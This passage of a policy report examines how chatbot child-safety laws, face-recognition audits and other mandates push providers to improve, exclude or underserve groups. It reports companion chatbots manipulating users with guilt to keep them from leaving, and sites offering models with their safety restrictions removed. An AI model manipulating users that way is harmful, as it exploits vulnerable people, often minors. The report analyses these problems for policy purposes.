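- assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially changed chatbot, and reduce those risks
- publish a child safety policy and maintain a protocol for users at risk of suicide or self-harm
- limit minors by default to one hour per session and two hours a day, and turn off notifications and long-term memory
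- take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of output, including encouragement of self-harm, simulated romance and excessive flattery
- undergo an independent audit by 2029 and every two years after that.

Only parents can change the default limits. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue need no audit until 2032, which lowers the fixed cost for smaller providers. The final audit rules are lighter than those in the June draft, which required an audit every year. A start-up trade group had complained that the draft imposed disproportionate costs on start-ups.

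The most important difference from AB 1064 is the reasonable-measures test. The committee's summary of the June draft called for "measures that prevent" harmful outputs, and the final version added the word "reasonable". A company that tests its chatbot carefully and fixes the problems it finds can therefore comply even if the chatbot occasionally fails. If a company fails to take such measures, public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Families can sue over actual harm, although Gizmodo reported that a late amendment narrowed the circumstances in which they can.

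In its letter to Newsom, OpenAI praised legislators for preserving teenagers' access to educational and safety-critical features. This support suggests that OpenAI expects it can serve minors under the law. However, OpenAI may also support the law because it can afford compliance more easily than smaller competitors can, so its support does not show that most providers will stay.

SB 1119 makes it easy for operators to withdraw service from minors and imposes no penalty for doing so. An operator that bars minors must check users' ages and publish a general description of its method. The law's definition of "operator" then exempts it from the other main duties, including the risk assessment, safety policy, time limits and audits.

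Another California law lowers the cost of finding out who is a minor. Under the Digital Age Assurance Act, operating systems and app stores supply an app with the user's age bracket. SB 1119 directs chatbot operators to rely on this signal where they can. An accurate signal helps a company apply safeguards to minors, but it also helps the company exclude them without locking out adults by mistake. In the earlier example with 10 million adult users, a 3% error rate made withdrawal more expensive than improvement, so the company would withdraw if the signal removed those errors.

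An operator can avoid checking ages by treating every user as a minor. Adults would then get the same time limits as minors unless the operator actually knew they were adults. That would probably suit a homework helper better than a companion app whose adult customers talk to it for hours.

Most of the new duties begin on 1 July 2027. The section on age checks has no start date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027 under the usual rule for California laws. SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's duties specific to minors, apparently from that date. Unless legislators correct this, California may have fewer chatbot protections for minors in the first half of 2027 than it had in 2026, though the general protocol for suicidal users would remain.

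AB 1709, another bill that Newsom signed, makes the choice even more explicit. It requires social media companies either to stop offering "addictive" features, such as endless scrolling, to users under 16 or to keep those users off their platforms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the bill defined these features broadly enough to create a full ban for under-16s.

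### New York's list of prohibited features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's S9051B on 28 October 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, which gives companies about nine weeks to comply. Its text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), defines 12 kinds of unsafe feature, including outputs that suggest the chatbot is human or has a relationship with the user, express its personal opinions, flatter the user, encourage secrecy, facilitate self-harm or contain sexually explicit material. The attorney general can add other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors.

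New York's prohibition covers any user in the state whom the company has not found to be an adult through a permitted age check. A company that does no checks must therefore remove the prohibited features for all its New York users. It can then keep serving minors, but it would need age checks to exclude them. This gives providers a reason to make the restricted service the default, especially if many adults would refuse to prove their age.

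The restricted service could still be difficult to provide. The law covers generative AI systems that hold an ongoing conversation, not just products sold as companions. It exempts customer-service tools and those for research, technical assistance or efficiency, but only if they cannot discuss anything outside that purpose. It has no general exception for providers that take reasonable measures, and a feature counts as unsafe if it produces a listed output "at any point" in an interaction. If a teenager asks which of two essay openings is better, a chatbot that replies "I prefer the second" might be expressing a personal opinion.

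The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. If each prohibited message counted separately, a thousand of them could cost $25 million. Regulators and courts may read the law less severely, but until they do, companies have to guess at both p1 and L. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a research group, told Levy that several categories are broadly worded or undefined, which could complicate enforcement.

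The rule on memory could make a chatbot less safe. It prohibits a chatbot from using information about a minor's health, well-being or personal matters if the information comes from an earlier session or is more than 12 hours old. If a teenager mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday and asks about painkillers on Wednesday, the chatbot is apparently not allowed to connect the two. California also turns off long-term memory by default, but makes an exception for information needed to keep the child safe. O'Leary argues that memory helps ChatGPT recognise worrying patterns. OpenAI has a commercial interest in keeping the feature, but the argument is consistent with the experiment by Kempermann and colleagues, in which advice looked less safe once the judge knew the user's circumstances.

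Business groups predicted that New York's law would reduce the services available to minors. In Sepe (2026), *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379*, the CCIA warned of a "chilling effect on beneficial AI for youth" and asked legislators to protect only children under 13. The Business Council of New York State, in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, said an earlier draft would cover tutoring, language-learning and accessibility tools. The final exemptions may protect some of these, but a tutoring tool that can also chat about a pupil's day would probably not be exempt.

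The bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, said that companies unable to make chatbots safe for children should not offer them to children, according to Citizen Portal's *Assembly approves child‑safety AI bill, restricting certain chatbot features for minors*, an automated account of the debate. A company that excludes minors for that reason would therefore be doing what the sponsor wanted.

### Connecticut's capability test and the other state laws

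By the start of September 2026, 12 states had passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that most of these laws require reasonable measures to protect minors from harms such as sexually explicit content and emotional manipulation. Connecticut instead bars companies from offering minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" specified harmful interactions. This is essentially the test that Newsom vetoed in California, and Connecticut's list of harms is longer than the other states'.

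The table compares the main approaches.

| Law | Standard for minors | If the provider bars minors | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1064 | Not foreseeably capable of listed harms | Standard no longer applies | Vetoed |
| California, SB 1119 | Reasonable measures, safety policy, time limits and audits | Must still check ages and describe how | Mostly July 2027 |
| New York, S9051B | None of the 12 unsafe features | Must still check ages to offer adults those features | January 2027 |
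| Connecticut | Not foreseeably capable of listed harms | Standard no longer applies | 2027 |
| Most other states | Reasonable measures | Standard no longer applies | Mostly 2027 |

Under each of these laws, a company can avoid the standard for minors by not serving them. The laws differ mainly in how attractive they make serving minors. Careful work to protect them lowers the risk of a penalty under a reasonable-measures test, but under Connecticut's test a company may do that work and still be liable.

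In most of the 12 states, the duties apply only if the company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor. A company can therefore also avoid the duties by not finding out how old its users are. Tobey and colleagues note that Colorado and Georgia limit this option by requiring commercially reasonable methods of estimating age, although Georgia does so only where the risk of sexually explicit content justifies it.

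No major provider appears to have announced that it will exclude minors because of the 2026 laws. It is too early to conclude much from this, because the strictest rules have not taken effect and companies may be waiting for regulations. From 2027, researchers can compare Connecticut with similar states that require only reasonable measures. If companies exclude minors in Connecticut but keep serving them elsewhere, Connecticut's capability test would be the likely cause.

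Even that comparison could be misleading. Connecticut has less than a tenth of California's population, so a company loses little by leaving and might have stayed if a larger state had adopted the same test. A company could also apply the strictest state's rules nationwide to avoid running several versions. If it therefore excluded all American minors, there would be no difference between states even though Connecticut's law had caused the exclusion.

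### The case for excluding minors

Withdrawal harms minors only if the service was doing them more good than harm. Many advocates believe companion chatbots do minors more harm than good. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that Bores argued legislators had to act to prevent deaths like Adam Raine's. On this view, closing a dangerous product to minors is a benefit of regulation, much like the exit of low-quality sellers in Leland's model of licensing.

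The lawsuits allege severe harm, but they do not show how common such harm is or how often chatbots cause it. The Florida case ended in a settlement, which does not establish what caused the boy's death. Even a small risk of death, however, could outweigh modest benefits to many users.

The Harvard researcher Julian De Freitas analysed 1,200 exchanges in which users said goodbye to the six most-downloaded companion apps, including Character.AI. In 37.4% of the replies, the chatbot used emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty about leaving. In a follow-up study, such tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. These figures come from The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026). They support the advocates' claim that product design is part of the problem, but they do not measure lasting harm to minors.

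Newsom was concerned that excluded minors would not learn how AI works or how to judge its answers. Losing accessibility tools could be even worse for a disabled pupil, who may have no good substitute. But these losses arise mainly when a company bars minors from a general assistant. Minors who lost access to Meta's AI characters could still use its assistant, so they lost much less than Newsom feared from AB 1064.

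Minors who lost access to chatbots may have lost something they valued. Common Sense Media reports that about a third of teenagers use AI companions for social purposes, and often find the conversations as satisfying as those with real friends. The group finds this concerning, but it might also benefit isolated teenagers, at least in the short run. Survey answers about satisfaction cannot show whether chatbots replace friends or make up for a lack of them.

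A 15-year-old whom an age check mistakes for an adult gets the adult product, without the time limits or parental warnings. This can also happen at a company that admits teenagers, but they have less reason to lie there because they can get a useful version by giving their real age. New York's default restrictions handle this problem better than exclusion does, because a user whose age has not been checked gets the safer version.

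### Where excluded users went

Some users who lost access moved to small companion sites with few safeguards. In June 2026, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reviewed dozens of such platforms and spoke to four developers. After Character.AI's ban, teenagers asked for alternatives on Reddit, and developers advertised their own sites there.

Dennis Colley, who launched the site HereHaven in January 2026, said openly that he was trying to profit from people leaving Character.AI and that its core users were roughly 16 to 25 years old. Minh Luong, who built OpenCharacter, said users arrived from Character.AI communities almost immediately. OpenCharacter let people connect AI models whose safety restrictions others had removed. Luong said most conversations were romantic or sexual and users tended to be young, but the site collected no data on age.

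Many of these sites asked users only to tick a box to prove their age. The Bureau found characters built around incest, coercion and self-harm, including one that sought a "perfect suicide partner". Noé Campo, who built Seewa AI in three weeks, could read every conversation on the site, although it told users their chats were encrypted and private.

The new state laws may do little about such sites. Seewa AI earned about $100 a month, and its developer works in Paris. A New York prosecutor would first have to find the site, and a large fine might be impossible to collect. In the one-year model, both p0 and the part of L that the owner would pay are small, so the owner does best by staying and changing nothing. A mandate can therefore lead a large company to exclude minors while barely affecting the small sites that recruit them.

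The Bureau's report is good evidence that this happens, but not of how often. OpenCharacter had 100,000 users by Luong's count and Seewa AI nearly 400, but neither figure shows how many were minors or had come from Character.AI. The report also does not give dates for when OpenCharacter's users arrived, so some may have left Character.AI because of its content filters rather than its age limit. The reporters looked for sites that were recruiting, so they would not have found teenagers who switched to ChatGPT, lied about their age to stay on Character.AI or stopped using companion chatbots.

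Whether exclusion makes minors safer depends on how many of them move to small sites and how much more dangerous those sites are. Nobody has measured either. Suppose a small site is five times as dangerous per user as the large platform, and excluded teenagers who do not move to such a site face no risk from chatbots. Exclusion then reduces total harm if fewer than one in five move, and increases it if more do. If the small site is ten times as dangerous, the threshold is one in ten.

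To measure them, researchers would need to survey the same teenagers before and after an exclusion, including some who had never used a companion. For the laws that take effect in 2027, they have a chance to start before the rules change.

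## What AI providers did about faces, languages and mental-health use

A company can hardly turn people away by skin tone, so if its face-analysis software fails people with darker skin, it will probably fix the software or withdraw it from everyone. Companies did both between 2018 and 2022, under pressure from published test results and later from protests against police violence. No law then required a minimum accuracy for each skin tone.

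### The Gender Shades audit

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three services that guessed from a photo whether a person was male or female. They were sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is called Face++. App developers could build these services into their own products, so mistakes could reach users who had never heard of the services.

The researchers examined two existing photo collections, in which 80% and 86% of the people were lighter-skinned. They therefore built their own collection from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on a six-point scale. The researchers then grouped the three lightest types together and the three darkest together.

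Each product classified between 88% and 94% of faces correctly overall, but misclassified between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women, compared with at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the photos but at least 61% of each product's mistakes.

Bad photos could have caused some of this, because the portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting than the others. So Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, where the portraits were consistent and included many lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people. The pattern remained, and every mistake Microsoft's software made on those photos involved a darker-skinned woman. Skin colour may not be the whole cause, since these women may also have had facial features or hairstyles that were rare in the companies' training data.

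### How the audited companies responded

The researchers sent the companies their results in December 2017 and published them, naming the companies, in February 2018. IBM released a new version after 66 days, and the other two took about six months. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports a second test in August 2018, which also covered Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos. The table shows how often each product misclassified darker-skinned women.

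| Company | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three audited companies improved. Errors on lighter-skinned faces also fell, by between 0.5 and 3.9 percentage points, so there was no levelling down and perhaps some spillover. The companies made the repair within months, so K in the one-year model must have been modest compared with the product's value. They attributed the improvement largely to more varied training data.

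Amazon and Kairos are a poor comparison group for showing what happens without an audit, because nobody had tested them in 2017. Amazon might have been improving just as fast from a worse start. Still, two of the audited companies cut their error rates by more than 85% soon after the bad publicity, while Amazon and Kairos, which had escaped it, were about as inaccurate in 2018 as the audited companies had been a year earlier. The audit probably caused at least part of the improvement.

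A company could not raise its score in the independent audit by declining difficult cases, as the surgeons with report cards could, but it could do so in its own tests. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on a similar set of photos, against 17% in the audit, but it counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. The audit also left out some cases, though to a lesser extent, because it excluded photos in which a product found no face.

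As part of the repair, IBM assembled a large, more diverse set of faces from photos people had posted on Flickr, without asking those people if it could use their photos to train face recognition.

### What IBM, Amazon and Microsoft withdrew

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM's chief executive told members of Congress in a letter that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software. The letter called for technology that helps police protect communities without promoting racial injustice (IBM, 2020). Meyer (2020) reports in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance* that the company opposed any use of facial recognition for those two purposes.

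IBM's exit was less complete than it sounded. ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*, citing Axios, notes that IBM would keep supporting existing clients. In 2023 IBM also won a British government contract that included face matching, which it said was not a general-purpose product. CNBC reported in 2020 that the business had brought in little revenue, so IBM gave up little by leaving and earned some goodwill, which makes X negative in the model.

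Two days after IBM's letter, Amazon stopped police from using its facial recognition software, Rekognition, for a year. It kept serving organisations that search for missing children and trafficking victims. Amazon said in *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* that the pause was meant to give Congress time to pass rules. Critics had cited research suggesting that Rekognition had trouble with darker-skinned faces, but Amazon disputed that research, according to Reuters' *Amazon Suspends Police Use of Its Facial Recognition Software for One Year*. Congress passed no such rules, and in 2021 Amazon extended the ban indefinitely.

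Microsoft also said in June 2020 that it would not sell facial recognition to American police until there was a federal law. Two years later, according to its notice to customers, it retired the features that guessed a person's emotion, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup. From June 2022, new customers needed approval to identify people by their faces. Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* explains that existing customers had until June 2023 to get it. Anyone could still use the software to find a face in a picture or check whether it was blurred.

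Natasha Crampton, who led Microsoft's work on responsible AI, said experts did not agree on what "emotions" are and doubted whether guesses about emotions from faces hold up across regions and demographic groups. She also mentioned privacy (Biometric Update's *Microsoft restricts facial recognition services, sunsets facial analysis*). Microsoft kept some of the retired features for Seeing AI, its app that describes the surroundings to blind people. A provider that withdraws a feature can make an exception for a group that particularly needs the feature.

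Microsoft scrapped its gender feature in 2022, even though by 2018 it had cut the error rate for darker-skinned women to 1.5%, the best result of the five companies. Poor accuracy is therefore very unlikely to have been the main reason. Amazon had the worst result and gave up only its police customers. There are too few companies to establish a pattern, but Microsoft and IBM show that a company may improve a product under pressure and later decide not to sell it.

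It is also unclear whether darker-skinned people lost anything. The customers were police forces and app developers, and the people in the photos mostly had no say. Someone the police might arrest because of a false match is better off if the police do not have the software. A crime victim or a missing child whom the software could have helped might be worse off, which is presumably why Amazon made its exceptions.

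### How large the gaps are now

Guessing someone's gender is a different task from recognising who someone is. Recognition software compares a new photo with stored ones, gives each pair a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. It can match the wrong person (a false positive) or miss the right one (a false negative). In 2019 NIST, the US standards institute, found that false-positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false-negative rates often differed by a factor of less than three.

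NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, concludes that the leading face recognition algorithms are very accurate but generally still make more errors for some groups than others. False positives are more common for Asian and African faces, for women, and for the old and the very young, with some exceptions. NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity and does not record skin tone, so its figures are not directly comparable with those from Gender Shades.

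The gap in error rates between groups varies widely from one algorithm to another. When NIST searched for people who were not in a database of about 350,000 travellers, one algorithm falsely matched East Asian women about 200 times as often as eastern European women. At a threshold that falsely matches two in 1,000 of the European women, it would falsely match about 400 in 1,000 of the East Asian women. Part of the gap arises because the database held more than three times as many East Asian women, which gave the software more chances to match them falsely. Adjusting for this with NIST's approximation still leaves a factor of about 60. With another algorithm in the same test, no group's rate was more than three times that of the eastern European women.

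If one supplier can keep the gap to a factor of three, as the second algorithm shows, a legal limit of five, for example, would not amount to a ban. NIST writes that some developers have addressed the gaps since 2019. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false positives can vary between groups even with excellent photos, for example because the training data included too few people from some groups. False negatives depend more on how the photo is taken, such as with poor lighting of dark skin or a camera at the wrong height. The developer can fix the first problem, but the airport or shop that installs the camera has to fix the second.

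A buyer who has to use an algorithm with uneven error rates can follow NIST's advice and set the threshold for the group with the most false positives. This protects that group without excluding it, but it also makes the software miss more true matches in every group, even those that had few false positives. A traveller from Poland might then have to show a passport more often at an automatic gate so that a traveller from China is not mistaken for someone else. Whether that counts as levelling down depends on the use. At an airport gate, a missed match causes a short delay, while a false match in a shop can lead staff to accuse an innocent customer. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, after the chain's system had produced thousands of false matches.

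NIST's rankings also give suppliers a reason to improve. Security World Market's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* reports that Idemia, a French company, advertises a top-tier fairness result alongside its accuracy results. Idemia is describing its own results, but a supplier would not advertise a fairness ranking unless it thought some buyers cared.

Software that estimates age from a face shows similar progress. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that in NIST's May 2026 results, average errors and demographic gaps were both falling among the newest algorithms. If a chatbot company uses face scans to keep minors out and the software misjudges East African women's ages more than other people's, it will lock more of those women out of a service meant for adults, although no rule mentions them.

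### Languages: weaker service, but few exits

Companies can restrict service by language much more easily than by skin tone, so if mandates or scrutiny led them to stop serving some groups, it would likely show in which languages they support.

Government AI safety institutes from several countries jointly tested two models in ten languages in 2025 and found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker in other languages than in English. MMLU-ProX, a 2025 benchmark that uses the same exam questions in 29 languages, found gaps of more than 20 percentage points between the best- and worst-served languages. The gaps are generally largest for languages with little written material online, such as several African ones. Newer models have narrowed the gaps in knowledge, but a model that answers exam questions well in a language can still fail to recognise how its speakers talk about suicide or abuse.

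So far, providers have mostly expanded the lists of languages they support. Meta named eight supported languages for its Llama 3.1 models in 2024 and 12 for Llama 4 a year later. Google added 110 languages to its translation service in 2024. But these companies faced no penalty for poor safety in any particular language, so their expansion shows only that adding languages is attractive when doing it badly has few consequences.

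### Counting moderators under the Digital Services Act

A reporting rule in the European Union's Digital Services Act comes close to a subgroup-specific mandate for languages. Online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months how many people they employ to moderate content in each official EU language. They must also report the moderators' qualifications and how accurate moderation is in each language. The Act does not set a minimum number of moderators for any language.

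In its first report, in autumn 2023, the social network X listed 2,294 moderators working in English, 81 in German and one in Latvian. The gap between German and Latvian is smaller relative to population, as Germany has about 83 million people and Latvia fewer than two million. Polish had far fewer moderators relative to population than either, with one for a country of about 37 million. Group size therefore does not explain X's choices very well. Germany already had a strict law on illegal online content, with large fines, which may be one reason why German had more moderators.

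X's next report, in March 2024, showed almost 20% fewer moderators and coverage of seven EU languages, down from 11. In May the European Commission demanded an explanation. Speakers of the four dropped languages could still post and read on X, but it no longer had human moderators for those languages. This is an example of a decline in quality, the least visible form of withdrawal.

The reporting duty made these cuts visible to outsiders but probably did not cause them, because X had been reducing its staff since Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. No large platform appears to have stopped serving an EU language to avoid the reports. The one-year model would predict this for a duty that costs little and sets no minimum standard. A platform would also gain little by leaving one language, because it would still have to file a report for the others.

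The number of moderators is a crude measure of moderation quality because software does much of the moderation, one person may cover several languages, and moderators may be badly trained. Accuracy figures would be more useful, but each platform defined and measured accuracy differently in the early reports. Platforms have had to use a common template since the reports due in early 2026, which should make comparisons easier.

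### Myanmar and the argument for staying out

The strongest argument for letting a company leave a language, or never enter it, comes from Myanmar. Facebook spread quickly there after 2013, when phones and mobile data became cheap, and had nearly 20 million users by 2018. For many of them it was practically the whole internet. Reuters reported in 2018 that in early 2015 only two Burmese speakers were reviewing problematic posts for the company.

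Hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, circulated widely on Facebook, some of it from accounts secretly run by Myanmar's army. In August 2017 the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. United Nations investigators concluded in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to those spreading hate and that its response had been slow and ineffective. The company later agreed that it had not done enough to keep people from using the platform to incite violence.

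No one can say how much of the violence would have happened without Facebook. The army had persecuted the Rohingya for decades and could have burned villages without a social network. But even a small contribution to a crime on this scale would outweigh a great deal of convenience. The people who suffered most were not mainly the ones who enjoyed the service, so Facebook can't be defended on the usual grounds that users can decide for themselves whether a product is worth the risk.

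After the criticism, Facebook improved its service and did not withdraw it. By the end of 2018 it had about 100 Burmese speakers reviewing content. It did switch off automatic translation from Burmese, after Reuters found that the feature had turned a call to kill Rohingya into a harmless sentence about a rainbow. A hundred reviewers were a trivial expense for a company that made more than $20 billion in profit in 2018. Facebook could have afforded them in 2015, so the case is better evidence for requiring a minimum standard than for expecting providers to withdraw. A small company with the same number of users and no money for reviewers would be the difficult case.

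The case against staying out is that people in Myanmar also used Facebook to get news, run businesses and find each other. Within days of seizing power in February 2021, the army ordered internet providers to block Facebook because opponents of the coup were using it to organise. The generals evidently thought their opponents would lose more from the block than the army would. A company that had left in 2015 to avoid doing harm would have imposed a similar loss on the same people.

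Facebook could also have taken a middle course by growing more slowly, or by limiting how easily posts spread in Burmese until it had enough people to review them. A regulator could ask for this by limiting the number of users a platform may have in a language according to its capacity to moderate that language. This would be a form of withdrawal that ends once the company has hired enough moderators.

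The comparison with chatbots is limited because a chatbot talks to one person at a time. It does not spread a user's hateful message to thousands of others, though people can post what it writes. Its failures in a small language are more likely to hurt the user, for instance when it mishandles a suicidal message. That weakens the case for not serving that language, because the person who runs the risk also gets the benefit and can, to some extent, judge it.

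### Woebot and the cost of being a medical product

Mental-health chatbots offer a test of whether regulation drives out providers that serve a vulnerable group. Woebot, launched in 2017, led users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, a common treatment for depression and anxiety. People wrote its replies in advance, so it could not improvise dangerous advice as a modern chatbot can. In an early trial with 70 students, symptoms of depression fell more over two weeks among those who used Woebot than among those who received an e-book. About 1.5 million people had used the app when the company closed it on 30 June 2025.

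The founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site STAT that the closure was largely due to the cost and difficulty of meeting the US Food and Drug Administration's requirements for marketing the product as a treatment. She also said AI was moving faster than the regulator. Woebot had experimented with large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, but the agency had not made clear how a company could get approval for a therapy product built on one.

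A founder has reasons to prefer this explanation to the alternative, which is that customers no longer wanted the product. By 2025 millions of people were discussing their problems with general chatbots, many of them for free, and a scripted program felt stiff by comparison. Both explanations can be true. Suppose, with invented figures, that a therapy app earns $6 million a year before regulatory costs, and that getting and keeping approval costs $4 million a year. The app makes a profit of $2 million. If general chatbots take half its earnings but it needs no approval, it makes $3 million. If it faces both the competition and the approval costs, it loses $1 million and closes. The app would have survived either one alone, so the founder and a critic who blames the competition can both be right.

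The two causes are connected because the regulator looks at what a company says its product is for. A company that promises to treat depression needs approval, while one that sells a general assistant usually does not, even if many of its users are depressed. The rule thus raises K for the specialist but not for its largest competitor, and this effect depends as much on which products the rule covers as on how strict it is.

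The earlier failure of Pear Therapeutics suggests a further cause, which is that insurers may not pay for such apps. Pear had obtained the agency's authorisation for three apps, for addiction and insomnia, but went bankrupt in April 2023. ChatGPT was then less than five months old and can hardly have been responsible. Pear's chief executive blamed insurers, which would not pay for the apps. Woebot might have failed for the same reason even if it had won authorisation.

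Later exits also had mixed causes. Joe Braidwood closed the therapy app Yara in November 2025, saying that AI could help with everyday stress but became dangerous for people in serious distress. The company was also short of money, and Illinois had just passed a law that bars AI from providing therapy. If Braidwood was right about the danger, the closure benefited the most vulnerable users, though the rest lost a useful service.

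The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that apps had responded in three ways to the law Illinois passed that August. The maker of Ash, another therapy app, blocked users in the state and told them that the law had banned apps like Ash while leaving general chatbots free to cause harm. Earkick stopped calling its product a counsellor and began calling it a chatbot for self-care. Other apps changed nothing. Because the law prohibits AI therapy outright, Ash's departure was closer to obeying a ban than to choosing to leave rather than improve. Earkick's response is more instructive, because it kept the same users and software and changed only how it described the product.

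## Measuring performance so that refusing people does not pay

A provider has an incentive to turn away people who are hard to serve if doing so raises the score on which a regulator or the public judges the provider. A regulator can weaken that incentive by adjusting scores for how hard people are to serve, by excluding the riskiest cases, or by counting the people the provider refused.

### Risk adjustment, step by step

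For New York's heart-surgery report cards, analysts divide a hospital's actual deaths by its expected deaths and multiply the result by the state's average death rate. *Case-mix and the use of control charts in monitoring mortality rates* (Marshall and Mohammed, 2007) describes how analysts calculate expected deaths. They use records from all hospitals to estimate each patient's chance of dying by logistic regression, in which the chance is 1/(1 + e^(−s)) and s is a weighted sum of the patient's traits. They then add up the chances for each hospital's patients.

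New York also publishes results for angioplasty, for which it collects about 40 risk factors per patient. *Comparative clinical outcomes and mortality risk* (Faizabadi, Farshid and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the figures for 2015. At Bellevue Hospital, 1.69% of angioplasty patients died, compared with 1.14% statewide. But Bellevue's patients were sicker than average, and the model predicted that 1.88% of them would die. Bellevue's adjusted rate was therefore 1.69 ÷ 1.88 × 1.14%, or 1.02%, slightly lower than the state's.

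The same calculation works for chatbots. Suppose that chatbots on average mishandle 2% of easy conversations with teenagers and 10% of hard ones, such as those with a teenager in distress. A quarter of all conversations are hard, so the average failure rate is 4%. Two companies each have 1,000 conversations:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy conversations | 900 | 500 |
| Hard conversations | 100 | 500 |
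| Expected failures | 28 | 60 |
| Actual failures | 30 | 54 |
| Failure rate before adjustment | 3.0% | 5.4% |
| Failure rate after adjustment | 4.3% | 3.6% |

Company B looks much worse before adjustment and better after it, so it has less reason to turn distressed teenagers away.

### Difficulty that the model does not measure

Chatbot companies, like surgeons, can see difficulty that the adjustment misses. In the example, suppose the hard conversations include mild cases, which chatbots mishandle 5% of the time, and severe ones, which they mishandle 15% of the time. The regulator's model does not distinguish between them, so it predicts 10% for both.

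A third company, C, has 500 easy conversations, 100 mild cases and 400 severe ones. An average chatbot would fail in 75 of these 1,000 conversations. Company C fails in 66, but the model predicts only 60 failures, so C's adjusted rate is 4.4%, worse than average. If C refuses all the severe cases, its adjusted rate falls to about 2.6% with the same software.

The New York model also changed from year to year. Marshall and Mohammed found that it counted diabetes as a risk factor in 1994, 1996, 1998 and 1999 but in no other year up to 2003. A surgeon deciding whether to accept a diabetic patient could not be sure the report would adjust for the disease.

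The model's predictions can help reveal selection. Marshall and Mohammed followed 27 New York hospitals for ten years and found 12 unusual changes in the predicted death rate of a hospital's patients, 11 of them falls. They take this, together with a 20% drop in operations across the state, as some evidence that hospitals were choosing lower-risk patients, although yearly changes in the model make the trend hard to interpret. An AI regulator could similarly check whether the requests a company answers become easier after a mandate takes effect, but it would have to use the same model of difficulty before and after.

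### When adjustment excuses poor service

From 1995 to 2002, New York's model included female sex as a risk factor for death after a bypass, with odds between 1.4 and 2.1 times those of men. If women's operations are harder for anatomical reasons, adjusting for sex is fair to surgeons. But if doctors diagnose women later or treat them less well, the adjustment hides the failure that a subgroup mandate should expose. The odds alone cannot show which explanation is right.

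The problem is clearer in speech recognition. If products on average get 25% of children's words wrong and 5% of adults', a model that adjusts for age will expect a 25% error rate for children, and a product that performs that badly will be rated average. If the model leaves age out, a product used mainly by children will look bad, and its maker will have a reason to stop serving them. A regulator can avoid both problems by reporting children's results separately and comparing them with a fixed minimum standard. It can still adjust those results for background noise and other difficulties that the maker does not control.

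Some demands for equality are impossible to meet. If one group has a health problem more often than another, a tool that warns of it generally cannot have both equal error rates and equally reliable warnings for the two groups. La Cava, Cohen and Aysola show this in *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination compliance in the affordable care act*, which discusses a US rule against discrimination by software that guides patient care.

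For example, imagine a program that detects users at risk of suicide in two groups of 1,000. In one group 200 people are at risk, and in the other 500. In both groups, the program detects 80% of those at risk and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Its warnings are right 67% of the time in the first group (160 of 240) and 89% of the time in the second (400 of 450). A law that required both these error rates and the accuracy of warnings to be equal across groups would give the provider a reason to drop one group, since improving the program would not solve the problem unless it became perfect. La Cava and colleagues recommend deciding which error does more harm. For suicide risk, that would probably mean requiring the program to detect a minimum share of at-risk users.

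### Leaving out patients in shock

A regulator can also exclude cases so risky that they would dominate a provider's results. *The Double-edged Sword of Public Mortality Reporting* (Zimmet, 2016) reports a death rate after angioplasty of more than 40% for patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts suddenly cannot pump enough blood, compared with about 0.6% for planned procedures. New York removed these patients from its published angioplasty results on a trial basis in 2006 and permanently in 2008.

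McCabe and colleagues compared heart-attack patients in shock before and after the change. In New York, the share who had angioplasty rose from 30.5% to 39.7%, and deaths in hospital fell from 47.1% to 35.5%. After adjustment for patients' traits, angioplasty became 28% more likely in New York and 9% more likely in four comparison states. Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (2016) reports that the risk of death also fell significantly faster in New York.

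A second study is less favourable. Bangalore, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York*, matched shock patients in New York with similar ones in Michigan, which did not publish such results.

| Shock patients who had angioplasty | New York | Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2005, before the exclusion | 31.1% | 41.2% |
| 2006–2007, trial exclusion | 39.8% | 52.6% |
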